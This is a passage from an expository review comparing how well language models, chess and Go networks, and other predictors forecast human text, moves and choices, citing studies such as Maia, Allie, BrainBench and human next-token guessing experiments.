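Defenders of imitation answer that the additional learning could keep the same objective. A model could continue to predict people over longer and longer periods, updating itself as it reads, and so learn the way they learn. This would avoid the Pac-Man problem, but it needs records of how someone's understanding changed, and people write little of that down. If a scientist kept a laboratory notebook for years, a model predicting the later pages could draw on the discoveries in the earlier ones. It would still have to learn how the scientist got from one discovery to the next,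 and much of that thinking may have happened between entries.

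## People and language models compared at predicting text

Researchers can compare language models with people by having both predict what comes next in the same document. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two such comparisons, one measuring top-1 accuracy and the other estimating log loss.

### Guessing the next token

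In the first experiment, players on a website saw the start of a random passage from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and guessed the next token. The site then revealed the right answer, and they guessed the token after that. Sixty people played for $30 an hour. Some were staff or advisers of Redwood Research, the AI safety laboratory behind the study, and the rest came from a Facebook group. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29 percent right. GPT-3 got 56 percent right on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, scored higher than every player.

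A few hours of practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they scored between 26 and 32 percent. The researchers left out the 6.3 percent of questions that players could not answer, such as those where the next token was a line break. They also checked whether seeing the test pages in training had helped the models. GPT-Neo-125M was right on 48.1 percent of tokens in documents from its training data and 48.3 percent in those held back from it, so memorization probably had little effect.

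An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Shlegeris and colleagues report that Goldstein and other neuroscientists (2022) had 50 people predict the transcript of a podcast. Their combined guesses were right 28 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for GPT-2.

The widely cited figure of about 12 for human perplexity is an extrapolation from a study in which people didn't predict any text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average log loss in bits, so lower is better. A 2020 presentation on GPT-3 compared this figure with the model's 20.5, which seemed to show that people predict text better. The human figure came from a 2017 study in which people rated how human various sentences sounded. The researchers plotted these ratings against the perplexity of some weak language models, then extended the curve far beyond their data to guess a human's perplexity.

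### Estimating a person's log loss

Log loss is harder to measure in people than top-1 accuracy. A person can't write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, and an experimenter can't ask how likely the correct token was without revealing it. In the second experiment, people therefore compared two tokens at a time.

Comparisons are enough because probabilities add up to one. Take "So long and thanks for" again, with "all" as the actual next word. Suppose someone considers "the" 0.75 times as likely as "all", "your" 0.34 times and "that" 0.18 times. If these are the only options, the person's probability for "all" must be 1 ÷ (1 + 0.75 + 0.34 + 0.18), or 0.44, which gives a loss of 1.18 bits. In general, if *h* is the person's probability and *y* the actual token,

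$$h(y) \;=\; \frac{1}{\sum_x h(x)/h(y)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including *y* itself.

Asking about every token would still take about 50,000 questions, so the researchers drew a few alternatives from GPT-2 small, which mostly generates likely tokens. Tokens that GPT-2 rarely generates get more weight in the sum, to account for similar tokens that weren't drawn. Participants saw a passage and two tokens, one real and one from GPT-2, and judged which was real by choosing one of 11 probabilities from 1 to 99 percent. Fifty-four people took part, and the estimate uses 1,640 comparisons covering 120 passages. The researchers had to assume that everyone shares the same probabilities, because nobody answered enough questions about one passage.

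People's estimated loss was higher than that of every model in the comparison, including a two-layer model with 14 million parameters. The researchers put the models' answers through the same procedure, and the result held when they rounded those answers to the 11 options people had.

The method uses only about ten alternatives per passage, so it tends to miss rare ones with large weights, which makes any predictor look better than it is. In a test on models with known losses, this error reached about half a bit, much less than the gap between people and models. The method can also make people look worse than they are, because some participants found the scoring hard to understand and people are bad at stating probabilities. Someone who says 99 percent but is right only 90 percent of the time has an average loss of 0.68 bits per comparison, while someone who picks the same tokens but says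 90 percent has a loss of 0.47. Part of the measured gap therefore comes from poor calibration rather than ignorance of what writers do.

### Whether the contest was fair

Players also had to guess GPT-2's tokens, which they had never studied. The vocabulary splits some words into pieces, so a player who had the right word in mind could still name the wrong piece. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, 62 percent of the total, the accuracy gap shrank considerably. Unfamiliar tokens may not explain all of that change, because the filter also removes many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

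Five hours of practice is very little compared with the years a professional Go player spends on the game. The researchers allow that some people might beat models like GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but they consider it very unlikely that even the best could beat much larger ones, and nobody has tested this by training someone to an expert level.

Older experiments avoid some of these problems by using single letters. Shannon based his estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter on the order of his subject's guesses, so the subject never had to state a probability. The lower figure estimates what an ideal predictor might achieve. The upper figure is closer to a human score, since a program could reach it by combining the subject's guesses with a table of how often the first guess, the second guess and so on were right. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on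 the next letter. If a correct bet pays 27 times the stake, to match the 26 letters and the space, a player who puts half their money on the right letter ends up with 13.5 times as much. A player's winnings over a long text can therefore be used to calculate their log loss, including the effect of poor calibration. Cover and King's estimate was about 1.3 bits per letter.

A token is about four and a half characters long, so 1.3 bits per letter is roughly 5.9 bits per token. On held-out documents, GPT-Neo-125M's loss was about 4.9 bits per token, and that of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, was 3.6. The comparison is rough because the texts were different, but it suggests that people are worse at predicting text than the small models by less than the paired comparisons imply.

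Another objection is that the models had read far more than people. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) estimates that an English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by the age of 12. Llama 3, a model from Meta, trained on about 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. People would probably predict better than the models if both had the same experience. This is a good reason not to call the models better learners, but they still predict better now. The gap also suggests that much of their advantage comes from the extra reading. A small network trained on millions of web pages has learned how recipes, match reports and press releases usually continue, so it can predict them better than a person without reasoning better.

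### Better prediction with worse writing

The models that predicted text better than people were poor writers. GPT-2 often became incoherent within a few paragraphs, and GPT-Neo-125M did not write well enough for any professional use. Shlegeris and colleagues attribute the contrast to the difference between writing one plausible continuation and assigning probabilities to all of them.

Log loss also penalizes different mistakes from the ones readers object to. Suppose a model divides 95 percent of its probability correctly among the words a person might write next and puts the other 5 percent on words that make no sense there. This adds only 0.07 bits to its loss on each word, but if the model writes 100 words by sampling, its chance of avoiding a senseless word is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. People hardly ever write a senseless word, but when they predict someone else's text, they give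 far too little probability to a surname they've never heard or a phrase they wouldn't use, and each of these can add ten bits or more to their loss.

Language models predicted text better than people years before they wrote better than people, when they were worse than people at almost everything else. This is strong evidence that a system can predict people's text better than they can without being more intelligent than they are in general. It doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim that text prediction can demand more than human intelligence, because these models were still far from perfect prediction. Their lead is also an average over ordinary web text, most of which is easy to predict.

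### Predicting the results of research

A harder test is to predict text that depends on facts about the world, such as the result of an experiment. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. It pairs each abstract with a version that has a different result, for example with "decreases" changed to "increases", but is still coherent. The task is to pick the original. A model's choice is the version with the lower perplexity, so the test measures text prediction directly.

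The 171 neuroscientists who passed the study's checks averaged 63.4 percent correct, where guessing gives 50 percent. Answers from those who rated themselves most expert on the topic were right 66.2 percent of the time. The 15 language models averaged 81.4 percent, and every one beat the human average. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones, and base models did better than versions further trained as chatbots.

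The models' accuracy fell sharply when they saw only the sentences with the result, so they must have been using the background and methods as well, not just spotting clumsy edits. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts.

Choosing between two abstracts is easier than forecasting an experiment from its design. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and they tend to choose background that leads up to it. A model could learn this habit, which has to do with how scientists write rather than how brains work. The neuroscientists had the same clues but may have paid more attention to the biology.

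A follow-up study, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (Luo, Ramscar and Love, 2024), shows that the task requires little general ability. The study trained GPT-2 networks from scratch solely on neuroscience papers, using 1.3 billion tokens. The smallest network, with 124 million parameters, matched the experts, and one with 774 million beat them. Networks trained on the same papers with every character in reverse order did just as well, although no person could learn neuroscience that way. Two decades of papers evidently contain enough patterns for a small network to outdo specialists at this task without conversational ability, common sense or any text about other subjects.

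The questions that were difficult for the models also tended to differ from those that were difficult for the experts. In the original study, the rank correlation between how difficult the questions were for a model and for the experts was 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order of difficulty. So the models outperformed the experts by doing something different from what the experts do.

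Results are less impressive when models have to do more than choose between two abstracts. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology that appeared after March 2025, too late for the models to have trained on them. Some questions were multiple choice, while others required a number or a written explanation. Experts got about 20 percent right, and the 15 models got between 14 and 26 percent. The strongest models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the leading ones.

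The experts were much better than the models at recognizing which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on outcomes they considered least predictable without doing the experiment to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20 percent of the time regardless of how predictable they rated the outcome. On BrainBench, however, models were more accurate when they were more confident, perhaps because the two studies measured confidence differently. BrainBench used the difference in perplexity between the two abstracts, while Sehwag and colleagues used the models' ratings of themselves, which can omit information contained in their probabilities.

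Giving models background knowledge chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about 3 points on average. When the models had to write the background themselves, they often did worse, because they introduced irrelevant or misleading assumptions. This is evidence against the idea that a model predicts results from a sound internal theory of the subject, at least in these fields.

Models seem to do better when the experiment is about people. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes work by Luke Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative size of effects in many social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts, even for unpublished studies it couldn't have read about. This is consistent with its having learned from what people write about themselves. The review also mentions weaknesses in predicting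 economic field experiments, particularly where gender, ethnicity or social norms are involved.

Forecasting contests compare models with skilled human forecasters. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave leading models 464 questions about future events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models did worse than forecasters with a record of good predictions, although models had been better than ordinary people at predicting web text for years. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the result describes only the models of that time.

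### What readers expect

The guessing game measures only what people can report, and a reader's brain may predict words that the reader couldn't name in time. Reading speed measures these predictions indirectly, because people read a word faster when the text before it makes the word likely. Researchers test how well a model's surprisal at each word, which is its log loss on that word, explains how long people spend reading it.

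For years, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite in 17 models from three families, the largest with 66 billion parameters. They used data from 181 people reading stories and ten people reading newspaper editorials. In each family, the fit to reading times got steadily worse as the models grew. The larger models underpredicted reading times at nouns and adjectives, especially names. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that the fit peaks after about two billion tokens of training and then declines.

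Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch to memory. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model predicts "Tupelo", while many readers have never learned the name or have forgotten it. Models also keep an exact record of the text so far. When a passage repeats, they predict the second copy almost perfectly, but readers don't speed up nearly as much as they would if they remembered every word. In experiments, limiting a model's access to earlier words usually improves its fit to human reading. Oh and Linzen consider the evidence preliminary, but it suggests that the models' lead comes from superhuman knowledge and memory, and none of it implies superhuman planning.

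Readers stumble badly over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, while language models rate its words as only mildly improbable. This may reflect a difference in processing. A model may be able to keep both readings open at once, whereas a reader commits to one and has to go back.

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) offers a different explanation. Readers' eyes usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, probably before the brain has fully worked out how it fits the sentence. Reading times may therefore reflect quick, shallow expectations based on things like how common a word is or how often it follows the one before. In data from 470 readers, these simple counts tracked reading times better than counts of longer sequences did. Michaelov and Levy then followed ten networks through training. The networks generally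 fitted reading times best when their predictions were most like the simple counts, and the fit got worse as they learned more about the context.

If that is right, large models fit reading times poorly because they use more of the context than people do before their eyes move on. A person who stopped to think might use that context too. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence for this, using predictions taken from a network's inner layers before the later layers had revised them. The inner layers of large models fitted human data as well as small models did, or better. The table shows the fit for two tasks that used the same stories. In self-paced reading, people press a button to see each new word. In the Maze task, they choose which of two words continues the sentence, which takes longer. Higher numbers mean a better fit,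 and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Task | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Maze | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |

Early layers best fit the quick task, and late layers best fit the slow one. A poor fit between a large model's final prediction and reading times is therefore weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view that a good predictor will think in ways unlike ours. But a good fit at some layer is also weak evidence that the model thinks as people do, since a table of word counts, which does no thinking, also fits reading times well. The separate patterns of difficulty for people and models on BrainBench are better evidence of a difference in thinking, because both answered the same question and had time to work on it.

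## Predicting human moves in chess and Go

Researchers can use hundreds of millions of online chess games played by people, each stored with both players' ratings, to compare how well a network predicts people with how well it plays. They usually score the predictions by top-1 accuracy, known in games as move-matching accuracy.

### What good prediction implies about strength

If you could predict with certainty every move a grandmaster would make, you could play as well as the grandmaster by making those moves yourself, even if you didn't understand them. The same holds for a player whose choices vary, as long as the probabilities you assign to their moves are exactly right in every position that might come up and you sample your own moves from them.

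A nearly perfect predictor also plays nearly as well. Let ε be the average statistical distance between the imitator's probabilities and the player's, over the positions the player reaches. The imitator's game can match the player's until their first different move, so over a game in which each makes *T* moves against the same opponent,

$$|S_{\text{imitator}} - S_{\text{player}}| \;\le\; T\varepsilon$$

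where *S* is the average score, counting 1 for a win and ½ for a draw. If ε is 0.001 and *T* is 40, the two scores differ by at most 0.04 points per game. If ε is 0.45, the limit is 18 points, which tells us nothing because a game is worth only one.

A move-matching accuracy of 55 percent doesn't determine ε. If the player varies a lot, a predictor with perfect probabilities might be right only 55 percent of the time and still play exactly as well as the player. A predictor can also match most of a player's moves and play badly. A program that copies a master exactly, except that it gives away its queen once every 40 moves, matches 97.5 percent of the master's moves and loses most of its games against other masters. An engine that finds better moves than the master might match only 45 percent and win nearly every game.

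### Nine networks and two engines

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compared chess engines with Maia, a set of nine neural networks trained to predict human moves. The games came from Lichess, a free chess website where the average rating is 1525 and a tenth of players are above 2000. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in the same 100-point rating band, and the nine bands run from 1100 to 1999.

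The researchers tested every program on 10,000 other games from each band, or about 500,000 positions per band. They left out very fast games, the first five moves by each side (which many players know by heart) and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

The engines were Stockfish, the computer world champion at the time, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero. Stockfish searches possible continuations to a set depth and scores the resulting positions with rules written by experts. Chess websites often limit this depth to give people an opponent they can beat, and the researchers tried 15 different limits. Leela learned by playing against itself, so the researchers tested eight versions from different stages of its training. The table shows where some of the programs did best. Leela's ratings are on its own scale and can't be compared with those of Lichess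 players.

| Program | Best accuracy (%) | Band where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1 | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4 | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1 | 1900 |
| Leela, rated 1000 | 26.3 | 1100 |
| Leela, rated 2700 | 40.2 | 1400 |
| Leela, rated 3200 | 46.0 | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on 1100 band | 50.8 | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1500 band | 52.2 | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on 1900 band | 52.9 | 1900 |

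Among versions of Stockfish limited to different search depths, the deepest and strongest was the best at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak players it would easily beat. This is some evidence that skill helps prediction, but the effect was small and uneven. Depth 1 did better than depth 5, and depths 11, 13 and 15 had nearly the same accuracy despite considerable differences in strength. Deeper search probably helps because even weak players look for good moves and often find them, while a shallow search makes different mistakes from the ones people make.

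Training on human games helped much more. Every Maia network predicted human moves better than every engine in all nine rating bands. Maia's lowest score, 46 percent, came from using the 1900 network to predict players rated 1100, and it equaled the highest score of any engine. Maia made its predictions in a single forward pass, without searching ahead.

All the programs were more accurate when one move was clearly better than the rest, as when a player can recapture a piece. It is hard to judge a player's strength from such moves. Maia's 1100 and 1900 networks ranked the same move first in 65 percent of positions. Yet under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1900 scores about 99 percent of the points against one rated 1100. The moves that decide games between such players are a minority, so a predictor could miss many of them without losing much accuracy.

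### Predicting mistakes

Maia predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones, but it still predicted bad moves better than Leela did. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to judge whether a person's next move would be a blunder, defined as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half the moves in the test were blunders, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The network was right 67.7 percent of the time when it saw only the board, and 71.7 percent when it also had details such as the players' ratings and remaining time.

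The researchers then took positions that many people had faced and had networks predict whether more than a tenth of those people had blundered. A larger network was right 76.9 percent of the time. Groups may be easier to predict than individuals because much of the randomness in single decisions averages out. In Kulveit's terms, some chess mistakes are systematic enough to predict. This test did not require the network to play better than the people who made them.

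### One network for many skill levels

The nine Maia networks were trained separately, so their predictions aren't very consistent across skill levels. They might predict that players at one level find the right move, those at the next level miss it, and those above find it again. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced them with one network that takes both players' ratings as input. They call a model's predictions for a position monotonic if the probability of the correct move never falls as the rating rises. Maia-2's predictions were monotonic in 27 percent of positions, compared with about 1 percent for the original networks.

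They also tested how well the engines and both versions of Maia predicted players in three groups. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Program | Up to 1600 | 1600–2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 3 | 36.2 | 38.3 | 40.7 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
| Leela, rated 3200 | 40.0 | 44.3 | 47.8 |
| Maia, 1100 | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Maia, 1900 | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
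| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 |

Searching 12 levels deeper improved Stockfish's accuracy in predicting human moves by 0.6 points for the weakest group of players and 3.9 points for the strongest. Extra skill therefore seems to help mainly in predicting players who are good enough to find the moves it reveals. Even for those players, extra skill is a poor substitute for data about people. A network trained only on players rated 1100 predicted the moves of players rated over 2000 slightly better than Stockfish did at depth 15.

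Maia-2 averaged 53.3 percent over the three groups, almost 2 points more than the best single Maia network. Choosing the best of the original networks for each group would narrow this lead to about 0.8 points. Maia-2's log loss was also lower, at about 2.0 bits per move compared with 2.2. When the researchers changed the rating of the player to move but kept the position the same, Maia-2's first choice changed in at most 22 percent of cases. Changing the opponent's rating changed the first choice in at most 6 percent.

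Tang and colleagues also tested whether Stockfish's evaluation of a position could be read from the network's internal numbers. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to those numbers. The evaluation was easier to read before the network combined the position with the players' ratings than afterward. After that step, it was easier to read when the network was predicting a stronger player.

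The researchers suggest that the network may be adjusting for human imperfections. If so, it partly resembles Yudkowsky's actress, who works out more than the character she is playing knows. But a probe only detects information, and the later layers may drop information they don't need to choose a move. The finding also doesn't show that the network judges positions better than a strong player.

### Adding search to a human-trained network

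McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that giving Maia a short tree search lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, even though people look ahead when they play. Searching longer made no difference.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, showed that the result depends on how far the search can depart from human habits. They used Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, which explores one line of play after another and puts more effort into the promising ones. At each position it next explores the move *a* with the highest value of

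$$Q(a) + c\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{n(a)+1}$$

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average result of the lines tried so far after move *a*, and τ(*a*) is the probability that the human-trained network gives *a*. *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has explored *a*, and *N* is the total for all moves. When the search ends, the most explored move becomes the prediction. The larger *c* is, the more the search favors moves that people usually play over moves that have led to good results so far.

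The search in effect favors winning moves but penalizes departures from the probabilities learned from human games. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also the part of log loss that comes from a mismatch between predicted and actual probabilities. If people play two moves about equally often and one leads to a slightly better position, the search can shift the prediction toward the better move. It will rarely choose a brilliant move to which the network assigns almost no probability.

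Jacob and colleagues explored 50 lines per move, using the existing Maia networks for chess and their own network for Go. Accuracies are in percent.

| Players predicted | No search | *c* = 10 | *c* = 5 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
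| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

The best setting added 0.2 points for players rated 1100 and 1.1 points for those rated 1900. With the smallest *c*, search lowered accuracy in every row, so the earlier failure probably happened because the search strayed too far from the network's probabilities. The best *c* was also smaller for stronger players, which fits the explanation that they look further ahead and pay more attention to small advantages.

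Search made the first-ranked move a better prediction and, after a correction to the probabilities, also reduced the log loss for players rated 1900 by about 1.5 percent. It helped even more when a network predicted players rated above those it had learned from, so a little search seems to change a network's choices roughly as practice changes people's.

Adding search improved playing strength far more than it improved prediction. Some search settings beat the same network without search in more than 90 percent of games and predicted human moves slightly better. For players rated 1900, the most accurate setting predicted about one more move correctly in every 90.

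### Allie and the strength of imitators

In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested a newer network, Allie, against people as well as on recorded games. Allie is a transformer that processes a game as a sequence of moves, the way a language model processes words. It learned from 91 million fast games on Lichess and takes both players' ratings as input. It predicts the next move, how long the person will think and who will win.

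On 884,049 test positions, Allie predicted 55.7 percent of the human moves correctly. The Maia network closest to the players' rating predicted 51.6 percent. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model not designed to play chess, predicted 53.7 percent when given the moves as text. It was far larger than the other two and may have been trained on more games, but its score shows that training a model to predict text can also produce a good predictor of chess players.

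Zhang and colleagues then added tree search guided by Allie's own predictions of who would win. These predictions, learned only from the results of human games, matched actual results about as well as Stockfish's evaluations did. One version used the same amount of search for every move, while the other, called adaptive search, used an amount proportional to the time Allie predicted a person would spend on the move. Both raised overall accuracy to only 55.9 percent, and adaptive search improved prediction only for players rated about 2300 or higher.

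The researchers also collected 7,483 games on Lichess between the programs and 2,412 people. The last two columns of the table give performance ratings, the ratings at which a player would be expected to get the same results against those opponents.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Against players rated about 1100 | Against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest Maia network | 51.6 | 1251 | 2138 |
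| Allie, no search | 55.7 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, fixed search | 55.9 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 55.9 | 1196 | 2528 |

Against the strongest opponents, adaptive search raised Allie's performance by 392 rating points. By the usual formula, a player with that advantage scores about 90 percent, yet overall accuracy in predicting human moves rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The two kinds of search were equally accurate, but their performance differed by 210 rating points. Allie without search was 4 percentage points more accurate than Maia but played no better against these opponents. Each figure comes from only part of the 7,483 games, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but accuracy was clearly a poor guide to strength.

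A program's strength also depends on how it picks its moves. The version of Allie without search sampled its moves from its predicted probabilities. When the same network instead always played the most likely move for a player rated 2500, its performance against the strongest opponents rose from 2136 to 2260.

Without search, Allie sometimes lost pieces in ways that strong players don't, like the imaginary program that gives away its queen. Search can catch such mistakes by examining the opponent's reply. Most of Allie's moves were already sound, so correcting the few bad ones barely changes its prediction accuracy but has a large effect on its game results.

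These results also show that imitators of weaker players can play better than the people they learned from. Jacob and colleagues report that the weakest Maia networks seem to outplay the people they imitate when they favor the most likely moves, probably because this averages away the mistakes of individual players. Maia's performance rating of 1251 against players rated about 1100 also suggests this.

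The evidence on stronger players is less consistent. Jacob and colleagues judged from the Maia programs' Lichess ratings that the 1900 network was hundreds of points weaker than the players it imitates, except in the very fastest games, where people have to rely on intuition. Zhang and colleagues found Maia about evenly matched with players up to 2100 in somewhat slower games than those, so speed doesn't fully explain the difference. Perhaps some people play less seriously against a program.

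Both groups agree that the shortfall grows as the players get better. Against people rated above 2400, Maia scored 12.5 percent and Allie without search scored 11.1 percent, although Allie had learned from games by players at that level. With adaptive search, Allie played them about evenly. Zhang and colleagues call this grandmaster strength, but a Lichess rating of 2500 is not an official rating. Players with that rating are in about the top 0.4 percent on the website.

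### The same split in Go

In DeepMind's work on Go, too, predicting human moves better did not mean playing better. AlphaGo started from a network trained to predict human moves, while AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also compared AlphaGo Zero's self-play network with one trained on human games, which predicted experts' moves more accurately but played worse.

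Learning to predict professionals' moves accurately hasn't made imitators as strong as professionals either. Jacob and colleagues trained their Go network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from the next two years. Without search, it predicted 57.8 percent of moves correctly, at least as good as any earlier network on that collection. They note that Go programs trained purely by imitation had not got past the middle expert ranks on online servers, even when they learned from much stronger players.

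Human professionals choose moves by reading out sequences, sometimes many moves deep, but the game record contains only the moves they played. A network that predicts many of those moves from patterns on the board, in a single forward pass, can still fail when a fight depends on one exact sequence.

### How far skill helps

A program with no knowledge of chess can predict some human moves. The program in *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (Zhong, Huang and Greenberg, 2025) predicts a move from how often that move has followed the previous four. It has no information about the rules or the position of the pieces. Zhong, Huang and Greenberg trained seven versions, each on players of a different level, and used them to estimate the level of the players in a game. They chose the version that best predicted the first 16 moves, counting both sides. Its level matched the players' level 31.7 percent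 of the time, compared with about 14 percent for guessing.

Counting was least accurate after about 25 moves by each side, when players have more reasonable choices. By then they have usually left familiar sequences, so a predictor needs some understanding of the position to do well. Accuracy at this stage was particularly low for novices and experts. Zhong and colleagues suggest that novices play erratically, while experts follow plans that don't show up in common patterns. A better understanding of chess might help predict the experts' moves, but it won't predict a novice's erratic ones.

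The most accurate predictor so far is Maia-3, a transformer with 79 million parameters introduced in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026). It treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adjusts how squares influence one another according to the position. Without search, it predicted 57.1 percent of human moves on Allie's test positions. Allie, which has more than four times as many parameters, predicted 55.9 percent with search. A version of Maia-3 with 5 million parameters predicted 55.4 percent.

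Maia-3's lead grew with the players' ratings, so a better network can bring gains in predicting strong players' moves that look similar to the gains from search. Maia-3 may have learned to look ahead a little within its forward pass, or it may just recognize patterns better, and the accuracy figures are consistent with both.

Monroe and colleagues used the same design to train another network on games that Leela played against itself. This network made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger and helped it win tournaments that included Stockfish. The researchers conclude that predicting people and playing well don't have to conflict. The design does suit both tasks, since both require a good representation of the board. But the two networks learned from different games, so the result doesn't show that training for one task produces ability at the other.

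Some information that improves prediction is almost useless for playing well. Apart from details such as castling rights and repeated positions, the best move in chess depends only on the current position, not on how the players reached it. Yet giving Maia the previous 12 moves, six by each side, raised its accuracy by about 3 points, more than any gain Jacob and colleagues got from search. Earlier moves can reveal a player's plan, including a bad one. Tang and colleagues left this history out of Maia-2 because they thought its effect was small, but Monroe and colleagues found a substantial gain from including seven earlier positions.

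For ordinary players, then, skill well beyond their own adds little to a predictor that has learned from their games. It helps more as the players improve, and might help even more with the best players in slow games, where they can think about a move for many minutes. The evidence is also thinnest for these players. Maia-2 puts everyone rated over 2000 into one group, and Zhang and colleagues point out that most online games are fast, which leaves much less data on slow ones.

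## How predictable one person's choices are

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. Someone who says that most people can be trusted may say the opposite two weeks later. If the change comes from a passing mood or a near tie between two opinions, no amount of intelligence would let a predictor foresee it from the person's history. The predictability ceiling is the best accuracy any predictor could reach with given information. It limits accuracy much as the entropy floor limits log loss.

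Chess records provide little evidence of how predictable one player's moves can be, because most positions after the opening come up only once. In surveys and laboratory experiments, researchers can ask the same person the same question twice, or give hundreds of people the same problem.

### Estimating a ceiling from repeated answers

Suppose a person repeats a yes-or-no answer 80 percent of the time, and each answer is an independent draw with the same odds. Write *p* for the probability of the likelier answer. Two answers agree if both are the likelier one or both are the other, so

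$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{0.6}}{2} \approx 0.887$$

Given these odds, a predictor that always picks the more likely answer is right about 89 percent of the time. The person's own second answer predicts the first less accurately, at 80 percent, because it is a random draw and is sometimes the less likely option.

Many studies divide a model's accuracy by retest agreement, which is how often people make the same choice when asked again, and treat 100 percent as the limit. In this example, retest agreement is 80 percent, so a model with 80 percent accuracy would score 100 percent, although it has reached only 90 percent of the true ceiling. A model at the true ceiling would score 111 percent.

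The figure of 89 percent also holds only if the person is equally unsure about every question. Suppose they are certain of 60 percent of their answers and toss a mental coin for the other 40 percent. They still repeat themselves 80 percent of the time, but the best possible accuracy is 80 percent too. So if the answers are independent, retest agreement of 80 percent means that the best possible accuracy is between 80 and 89 percent.

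A person's answers to the two surveys may also not be independent. People who remember their first answer and repeat it seem more predictable than they are. Those who really changed their minds between the surveys seem less predictable than they were at the time of the first.

Like the entropy floor, the ceiling depends on what information the predictor has. The calculation above assumes that the predictor has the person's odds on each question but no information about the particular day, such as whether the person slept badly the night before.

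### Many people facing the same choice

Researchers can also estimate a ceiling by pooling the answers of many people. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use a lookup table, which predicts that a person will do whatever other people typically did when they faced the same problem. With enough answers to each problem, no rule that sees only the problem can do noticeably better. They then measure a theory's completeness, the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that it achieves:

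$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{table}}}$$

Here *E* is the average error on new answers. In the table below, it is the share of wrong predictions for the games and the average squared error for the other tasks.

| Task | Naive guess | Theory | Lookup table | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a price on a lottery | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
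| Choosing an action in a new game | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| The same, where one action has a much better average payoff | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Making up coin flips | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

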